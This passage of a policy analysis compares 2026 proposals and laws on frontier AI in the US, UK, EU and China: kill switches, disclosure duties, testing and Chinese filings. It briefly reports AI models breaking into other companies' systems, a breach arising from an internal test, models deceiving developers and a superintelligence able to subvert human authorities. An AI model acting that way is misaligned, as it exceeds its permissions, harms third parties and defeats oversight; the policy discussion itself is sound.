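Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a working off switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. According to CNA's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, the department could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

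According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others would have to comply only if it had earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would report covered incidents within 15 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

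The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. That attack began during one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Read literally, the revenue test would also exempt a new model, which has earned nothing in the previous year, unless the department treated it as a continuation of an older product.

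Adam Thierer, the R Street analyst who had opposed licensing, also opposes this bill. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the government was very unlikely to use such a power in time to stop an intrusion. He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and then stop competing to be safer. The first criticism is persuasive for an attack that takes minutes but weaker for one that lasts days. Requiring a working switch would also help the developer even if the government never gave an order.

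Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and pay outside evaluators, whose fees could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then go to court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under Anthropic's bill, officials would have to persuade a judge before they could stop anything, while under the FRONTIER Act they could act first and defend the order afterward.

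| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | Could they do it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, even during development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A risky action the developer did not intend | Apparently not, unless the company already offers the system to others |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass injury or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | Yes |

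After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved.

### Why start with disclosure?

Disclosure costs the government little because no official has to review a model before its release. California needs a few people to receive reports and a lawyer to sue when something goes wrong. Journalists, researchers, customers and competitors can do much of the reading at no cost to the state, although they see only what a company chooses to publish.

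Requiring each company to state its own limits in a framework also lets a legislature act before anyone knows what a safe model looks like. Newsom could sign SB 53, for example, without settling how much help with a pathogen is too much. If several companies adopt the same limit, lawmakers could consider making it a common standard. The FRONTIER Act would take this next step by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks.

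One argument for disclosure is that it produces evidence about how well safety tests work, which a licensing agency would struggle to collect from the few dangerous models it saw. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a few years of honest incident reports could show which tests had failed to predict problems.

The amount of evidence regulators get from a law depends on what it counts as an incident, and SB 53's definition is disappointing. It counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. This excludes most near misses, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers loss of control and the theft of model weights whether or not anyone gets hurt, and would give regulators far more to learn from.

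### What a report cannot do

The most serious objection is that companies write the plans they have to follow. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken the law, while a competitor that promises three and runs three has not. Lawyers may therefore advise their clients to promise less or to use vaguer words. Public criticism of thin plans encourages companies to promise more, but mostly those whose customers care about safety.

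An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards it had not put in place. OpenAI denied this and said that its framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed sentence and could rewrite it, but outsiders could allege a violation of the law because SB 53 had turned a voluntary promise into one the state could enforce.

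There is little other evidence on compliance. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, New York's law has not taken effect, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

The other main objection is that the law can act too late. Wiener had defended SB 1047 by saying that society kept "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands", a criticism that also applies to parts of SB 53, the law he eventually got. Under SB 53, the public may first read about a model's dangers on the day the model becomes available to everyone, including people who want to misuse it. A company has 15 days to report an ordinary critical incident after discovering it. In the meantime, it can switch off a model on its own servers, but not one whose weights are already public.

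Whistleblowers are the best chance of an earlier warning. SB 53 protects covered employees who tell the authorities that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These employees may know of the danger months before a release, and they can compare what they see at work with the company's published framework. But even if an employee came forward in time, SB 53 would not let California's Attorney General stop the launch just because the model was dangerous.

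## What happened to the United Kingdom's promised frontier AI law?

In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 ministers had not introduced a bill, and developers did not need approval from any British official to release a model. The planned law was probably weaker than a licensing requirement. The only version whose contents the press reported would have made developers submit their models for testing.

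### Existing regulators, or a license like a reactor's

In March 2023, the Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as those for privacy, competition and communications, instead of creating a new one (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, called this a "common-sense, outcomes-oriented approach" in her foreword. The government also asked whether "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, would support innovation.

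IBM asked the US Senate for something similar two months later. Both approaches had the same weakness with general-purpose models, which have no particular use before release.

Lucy Powell, Labour's spokesperson on culture and digital policy, wanted to go much further. In June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman's first Senate testimony, she argued that developers should need a government license to work on advanced AI. She suggested that an arm's-length body (a public agency outside ministers' daily control) could run the system, as with medicines and nuclear power, according to The Spectator Australia's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023).

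Taken literally, Powell's proposal was for a license to develop models, so the comparison with nuclear power fits it better than the one with medicines. Labour's 2024 election manifesto dropped the license but still targeted the companies she had wanted to regulate, promising binding regulation for the few developing the most powerful models.

### Testing by agreement

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and his government set up the AI Safety Institute the same month. The big developers agreed to let the institute examine new models before their public release, which gave government officials early access that the white paper had not provided.

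Parliament never gave the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, any legal power over developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an accident, or that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. If the institute's testers found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, they could warn the company and brief ministers, but they could not stop the release.

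The arrangement still worked well for almost three years. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* quotes no developer that had refused access. It reports AI minister Kanishka Narayan's claim that Britain was the only country besides the United States that could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access resumed after 17 days. They conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access, and that changing this would require legislation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that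 Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the models the institute was testing by October 12.

### A promise in one sentence

At the start of each session of Parliament, the monarch reads out the laws that the government plans to propose. In July 2024 King Charles announced that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models (Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). "Seek to establish" is a weak commitment, and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that specific details of the widely expected AI bill were missing.

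The government then missed one date after another. The table draws on Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion piece by a supporter of AI legislation, and Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* (June 2025), a report in Romanian.

| When | What was supposed to happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | A draft bill would be ready | The government published no draft |
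| June 2025 | Technology secretary Peter Kyle planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next session | That session opened in May 2026 without one |
| Late autumn 2025 | A consultation on AI legislation would follow | None had appeared by March 2026 |

Computer Weekly notes that the government had indicated that rules for frontier AI would need primary legislation (an act of Parliament). Ministers therefore could not have fulfilled the promise by issuing new guidance to regulators.

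The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, did not mention an AI bill. The government instead put AI measures into bills on other subjects, according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). One would let businesses test products, including AI, in sandboxes, and another would create a legal framework for police use of facial recognition. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* calls the absence of an AI bill conspicuous.

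### Would the bill have licensed models?

The official wording leaves unclear whether the bill would have required licenses, because the government could "place requirements" on developers through anything from a registration form to a license. The best evidence is Mediafax's description of the original plan, a narrow bill that would have covered language models like ChatGPT and required companies to submit them to the AI Security Institute for testing.

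The bill as described would have required testing, not a license. A developer would have had to let the institute examine its model, but nothing in the description suggests that the model had to pass or that officials could refuse its release. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the US Senate had the same limit. Before introducing the bill, ministers might have added a power to block releases, but they would then have had to turn a research institute into a regulator or create a new regulator. When Kyle decided on a larger bill, the addition Mediafax reports was copyright, not approval before release.

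Even so, compulsory testing would have mattered in September 2026. Suppose Parliament had passed the narrow bill, with a duty to submit each model before its British launch, and the White House had then asked OpenAI to keep a new model from the institute. OpenAI could have defied the White House, broken British law or launched later in Britain than in America, and it would very likely have launched later. The law would therefore have protected British users from an untested model by making them wait, but it would not have given the institute access to the model any sooner.

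### Four explanations for the delay

Reports and commentators have offered several reasons why the bill never came. They fit different parts of the two and a half years.

British musicians and writers, including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush, objected to a plan that would have let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The House of Lords voted to make AI companies disclose whether they used such works, and the dispute delayed a separate data bill for months. By June 2025 the government wanted the AI bill to cover copyright too, which tied a rule for a few developers to a heated political dispute.

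This probably contributed to the delay after mid-2025, but it cannot explain why no draft appeared in 2024, when the plan was still narrow, or why there was still no bill in 2026. The government published its report and impact assessment on copyright and AI on March 18, according to a minister's statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026), but the King's Speech eight weeks later did not include an AI bill. Ministers could have returned to the narrow version at any time, since testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not depend on who owns its training data.

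The government had enough parliamentary time to fit in a short bill about a handful of companies if it had wanted one badly enough. The session that began in July 2024 ran for 21 months, according to the Institute for Government, a research group that studies how British government works. Ministers announced 37 more bills in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

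The Institute for Government makes the fair counterpoint that the number of bills is a poor measure of their size or difficulty. A short AI bill might have grown, because members of both houses would have tried to add copyright, chatbots and children's safety to it, much as they had used the data bill to fight about copyright. Ministers may have feared these additions more than the time needed to debate their own text.

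Mediafax attributes the first postponement to the British government's wish to align with the Trump administration. The timing fits fairly well, since the draft was due at the end of 2024, just after Trump's election, and he revoked Biden's reporting rule for large models the following January. A British law on testing American models would have caused early friction with the new president, who opposed such rules at home.

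If ministers hoped that restraint would keep the American models coming, the 17 days in September 2026 were a disappointing result. Washington's influence also became a less convincing explanation for the lack of a law that autumn, because Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, openly disagreed with Trump about AI and still did not propose one. But a statute is more likely than a speech to provoke retaliation, so Washington may still have influenced what ministers were willing to put into law.

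**Investment.** According to the same report, ministers aligned with Trump partly because they did not want to discourage AI investment. The two motives are hard to separate because both led ministers to avoid rules stricter than America's. Of the four explanations, this one covers the longest period. Conservative ministers justified the white paper partly on grounds of innovation in 2023, and IBTimes UK describes the Labour government in August 2026 as still trying to make Britain Europe's leading destination for AI investment.

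It is unclear whether the law would have driven investment away. The developers it covered were already handing over their models voluntarily, so a duty to continue would have added little to their burden. The law might even have helped British firms that test and check AI systems, because requiring testing would have given them customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put that industry at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. Ministers seem to have worried mostly about what a frontier AI law would signal to American investors, and there is no good way to measure that.

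Public opinion was not the obstacle. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 88 percent of respondents wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. This result is more informative than the American polls about "more regulation" because it concerns a specific power, though that power is closer to a stop order than to a license.

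### What members of Parliament proposed instead

In May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that the government was building up the AI Security Institute, developing a wider industry to check AI systems, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. This was close to the Conservative position of 2023. In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, he told Reuters that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer gave enough protection.

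While that decision was pending, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would ban developing or using such systems, and would have the government monitor and restrict their "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build one.

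Sobel's bill is a ban rather than a license, and its definition leaves out some of what licensing was meant to cover. For example, a model that gave a terrorist good instructions for making a virus would threaten national security without necessarily getting around human authorities. The definition also depends on what a system can do, so until a system exists, the bill would have to rely mostly on its restrictions on precursors.

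More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from members outside the government rarely become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was scheduled for its first full debate on November 13 and was unlikely to get much further without the government's backing. The same article describes a report in which the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for a new AI bill to deal with the "scale and seriousness" of the threat to human rights.

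The House of Lords, meanwhile, had a government bill to work on. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and power supplies from attack, but several peers tried to use it to regulate AI:

- Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments connected with statutory powers for the AI Security Institute.
- Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, to replace a system he considered fragmented.
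- Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" for AI emergencies.

The government rejected the single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. It also rejected the kill switch, arguing that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. That argument is right about a model that criminals run abroad or download, but it is weaker for a service that British hospitals and banks have connected to their own systems, because cutting off access would remove at least some of the danger. The same reasoning would count more strongly against a British license, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and could release them everywhere else.

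### October: a wider power in the cyber bill?

Narayan went further in a speech on October 12. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, which still left that judgment to them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* also reports her concern that a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to the AI companies.

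A week later the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) appears to discuss the same amendment, but describes it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

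If Smith is right, a law on another subject was about to give ministers much of what the 2024 bill would have given them. They could have demanded access to a model without relying on the developer's goodwill. How much this would matter before a release depends on the detailed rules. A power to test at any time could come close to the original plan, but a power to investigate only after an incident would come too late to inform a launch decision. Under either power, developers could still release a model without waiting for consent.

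### The position in November and December 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the strongest official call for control over releases in a report published on November 18. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator would be able to require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use.

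The committee also wanted developers of high-risk systems to produce safety evidence before release, with independent scrutiny. Together with the power to prohibit, this would come close to a deployment license. It remains open whether a developer would have to wait for an answer or could go ahead unless the regulator objected. The committee sensibly proposed that ministers decide how much risk the country should accept, the institute supply the technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the result. The institute would then not have to punish the companies whose cooperation it needs for research.

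On the same day, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was about to open a debate calling for regulation. A committee report and a debate can put pressure on ministers but cannot force them to introduce a bill.

When senior MPs questioned Burnham on November 30, he warned that AI was at a "tipping point" and might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He proposed mostly international remedies. Britain would lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wanted G20 members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" under which people would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers managed risk.

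At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the latest budget provided another £500 million for work that included testing frontier models and defending public services. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a frontier AI bill, and the cyber bill had still not passed. He hoped to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027, more than three years after the King's Speech that promised a law.

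## Do the European Union and China require approval before release?

The European Union does not require approval before a frontier model is released, though Senator Cruz asked Sam Altman in 2025 about copying Europe's "prior approval" process. It does require developers to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about very large models and to manage their risks. China comes much closer to requiring a license. Its written rules ask companies to assess and file their public chatbots, but in practice officials have also tested chatbots before launch and held back those that did not satisfy them.

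### What Europe asks of the largest models

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, enforced by the Commission's AI Office. According to the law firm Steptoe, the office applies the chapter to models that were trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and adds further duties.

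First, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Developers can know that a model will cross the threshold before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company that decides in March to use 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model for release in November should therefore notify the Commission that spring.

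The developer can argue in its notification that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can designate a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This is a sensible way to use a compute threshold, since officials can correct it in both directions. Under the American FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the thresholds.

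Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks that concern the Commission: biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

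A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then judges for itself whether a new model stays within that limit. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of launch, so officials may not see the report until launch day. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing, but both must still obey the law.

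### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million. California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation.

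The European Commission's strongest power is in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request that a developer restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It may also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer.

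The European Commission's power to block a model from the market is a stop order rather than a license. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but a developer would not have to wait for the result. A recall could not retrieve weights that had already been published.

The Commission used its new powers within a month. On August 29 it sent developers, including some of the most advanced, binding requests for information about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the models.

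The Commission has limited capacity to evaluate models. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. A team of 36 could examine a few models closely but would struggle to approve every release, so having no licensing duty at least fits the Commission's resources.

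### The check that must come before sale

The AI Act requires a check before sale for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In this check, called a conformity assessment, the provider must show that the system meets the law's requirements for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. The provider then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product, as toy makers do.

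For most of the high-risk uses the law lists, the provider does this assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside check. A company that assesses its own hiring software can therefore start selling it without asking an official, but the law requires it to finish the assessment first.

The EU has postponed these rules until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Once they apply, a bank's loan software will need an assessment even if it runs on a modest model, but companies will be able to sell even the most capable model as a general assistant without one.

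### Why Europe did not send frontier models to outside assessors

That odd result comes partly from the law's origins. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, as a law on products and their uses. A conformity assessment checks a system against its intended purpose. For example, an assessor can check whether hiring software treats women fairly, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Europe also had no technical standards for such models in 2023.

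The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the law would have required developers of foundation models to test them with the help of independent experts and register them in an EU database. The experts could not have vetoed a model's release. In October, negotiators discussed a compromise that included regular outside testing of the most capable models.

In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves and called in a joint paper for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They argued, much as IBM had to the US Senate in May, that the risks came from how people used AI. Under their proposal, developers would have published "model cards" describing what their models could do and where they failed, and would have faced no penalties at first.

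France and Germany also had companies to protect. Their governments hoped that two young developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, would compete with American companies, and both developers lobbied against strict rules. Opposition from these challengers and their governments fits the argument that regulation entrenches incumbents, though companies of any size may dislike being regulated.

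In December, the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk. A code of practice would supply the details. The three governments lost on the main point, since the duties are compulsory and carry fines. But the Parliament had wanted independent experts to take part in every evaluation, and the final law does not require that.

The European Parliament's text did not include a license requirement, so these governments did not defeat one. The dispute was about whether developers should have enforceable duties at all, and even the stricter side was not asking for outside approval.

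The timing also weakens Altman's complaint to Congress in May 2025 about delays in Europe, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until that August. Before then, those duties could have delayed OpenAI's products only if the company was preparing to comply with them. Other European laws, such as the one on data protection, may also have caused delays.

### China's rules and what officials do with them

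China regulates generative AI services rather than the models behind them. Under Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if its service can influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots and image generators. Officials can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

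On paper, a filing is not a license. Article 23 mentions permits separately, for services that need one under another law. The older regulation on algorithm filings even lets a company file up to ten working days after its service starts.

In practice, the procedure has been stricter. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The interviews took place between April and June 2024. The lawyers described two procedures:

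1. The company makes an ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. For a public-facing generative service, it then makes a second, much harder filing. It submits a security self-assessment, its rules for labeling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, accounts for testing the model before launch.
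4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds.

Some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside agencies to run these tests. They disagreed about whether provincial offices did their own testing or passed the documents to Beijing, and practice may have differed between provinces.

Scholars have disagreed about how to describe this process. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many companies only had to register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The two procedures have similar names, which may explain part of the disagreement. The evidence from 2024 suggests that Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better. Officials saw them before launch and could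 keep them offline, so the second filing worked as a deployment license, though it wasn't called one.

It is less certain whether officials are still as strict in 2026. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the full procedure for riskier models. In August of that year, the CAC's head promised to lower costs for companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy as moving in cycles between control and growth, depending on how the country sees its economy and technological position. Because the rules are so loosely written, officials can tighten or relax the review without changing the law.

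China enforces its filing requirement. A national campaign in 2025 began by targeting unfiled models, and Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of that year's developments, finds that local penalties were mostly for content and filing violations.

### More than 1,200 filings

Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services in China by October 31, 2026, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on November 20. Local offices had separately registered another 955 applications that use an already filed model. Earlier totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*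 (2026).

| End of | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings have risen from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. ABC Color notes that these figures are not counts of models or companies, because one company can file several services. Frontier models must be a small fraction of the total.

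The CAC publishes only the successes, so nobody outside the government knows how many services officials have held up for a year or how many companies gave up. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company could not really fail, because it could always change the model and try again.

### A test for forbidden answers

China now has a detailed standard for these services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. This group also includes terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, the rights of other people, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

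To assess a service, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model should not be able to pass by refusing to discuss politics.

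The standard also bars developers from training on a source if more than 5 percent of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Developers must check their models regularly for backdoors, so the standard covers security as well as censorship.

A pass mark of 90 percent suits this purpose. If a chatbot gives 80 objectionable answers out of 1,000, the company can block more keywords and officials can keep watching after launch. The same pass mark would be useless for biological weapons, where one correct set of instructions could be enough. The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to design a pathogen, break into computers or escape human control. Some dangerous answers might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but a test of answers to forbidden questions is a poor measure of what a model can do when it works for hours with tools.

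Developers run the standard's tests themselves or commission them, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, which explains what appears to be an earlier version. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the current version, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. American critics of licensing feared that leading companies would shape the official tests, and in China such companies openly helped write the standard. CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translates such documents, doubts how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards while rushing to develop new models.

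### What a company can do without filing

The 2023 measures exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without a filing. The measures have no equivalent of a development license or of the rule on internal deployment in *Certified Safe*.

It is less clear whether the measures cover published weights, because they apply to those who provide a service to the public, and uploading a file for others to run is not obviously a service. A company that puts a filed model into a Chinese app has to register the app, but registration does not control copies of the weights already on computers in Europe. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that since June 2026 Chinese officials have discussed restricting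 foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, but it reports no decision. The officials would have had less need for those talks if filing already let them control publication abroad.

The three systems cover quite different things:

| | EU, general-purpose model above 10^25 operations | EU, high-risk system | China, public generative AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks | Complete a conformity assessment | Complete an assessment and filing |
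| Who judges the evidence first | The developer | Usually the provider; sometimes an outside body | The developer, then officials |
| Does release wait for an official? | No | No | In practice yes, on the evidence from 2024 |
| Main concern | Large-scale harm | Safety and rights in a particular use | Forbidden content |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | Not until December 2027 or later | Yes |

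China may eventually require a formal license. Its legislature has put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has published no draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A model law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require licenses for high-risk AI activities.

### Has review before release held China back?

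China's experience shows that AI development can survive a review before release, contrary to the strongest claim against licensing. DeepSeek's R1 model impressed observers worldwide in January 2025, a year and a half after the measures took effect. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and others kept improving their models that year, and according to Mondaq, some approached or reached the international lead on certain metrics. By mid-2026, more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI.

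Chinese AI might still have advanced faster without review, and the companies that suffered most may be ones nobody has heard of. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that a filing costs tens of thousands of yuan (several thousand dollars) and takes months to review. The expense would be minor for a large laboratory but might matter to a student start-up. Some local governments subsidize companies that have filed, which offsets some of the expense and gives companies a reason to file.

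The effect on frontier research is even harder to infer, because much of that research falls outside the review. A Chinese laboratory can train its next model, use it internally and apparently publish the weights while it waits to release a chatbot to the public in China. It can also launch abroad first or sell to businesses, although officials have sometimes applied the filing rules to business products too. The licenses proposed in Washington would have blocked several of these options, so they could have slowed a developer more than China's filing does.

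China also set up its system quickly. Companies had completed 64 filings by the end of 2023, less than five months after the measures took effect, whereas the Stanford brief of that year predicted that a licensing system would take months or years to establish. But the regulators started before the standards were ready. The first detailed technical document came out in February 2024, and the national standard took effect 21 months later. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice came first and formal law might follow.

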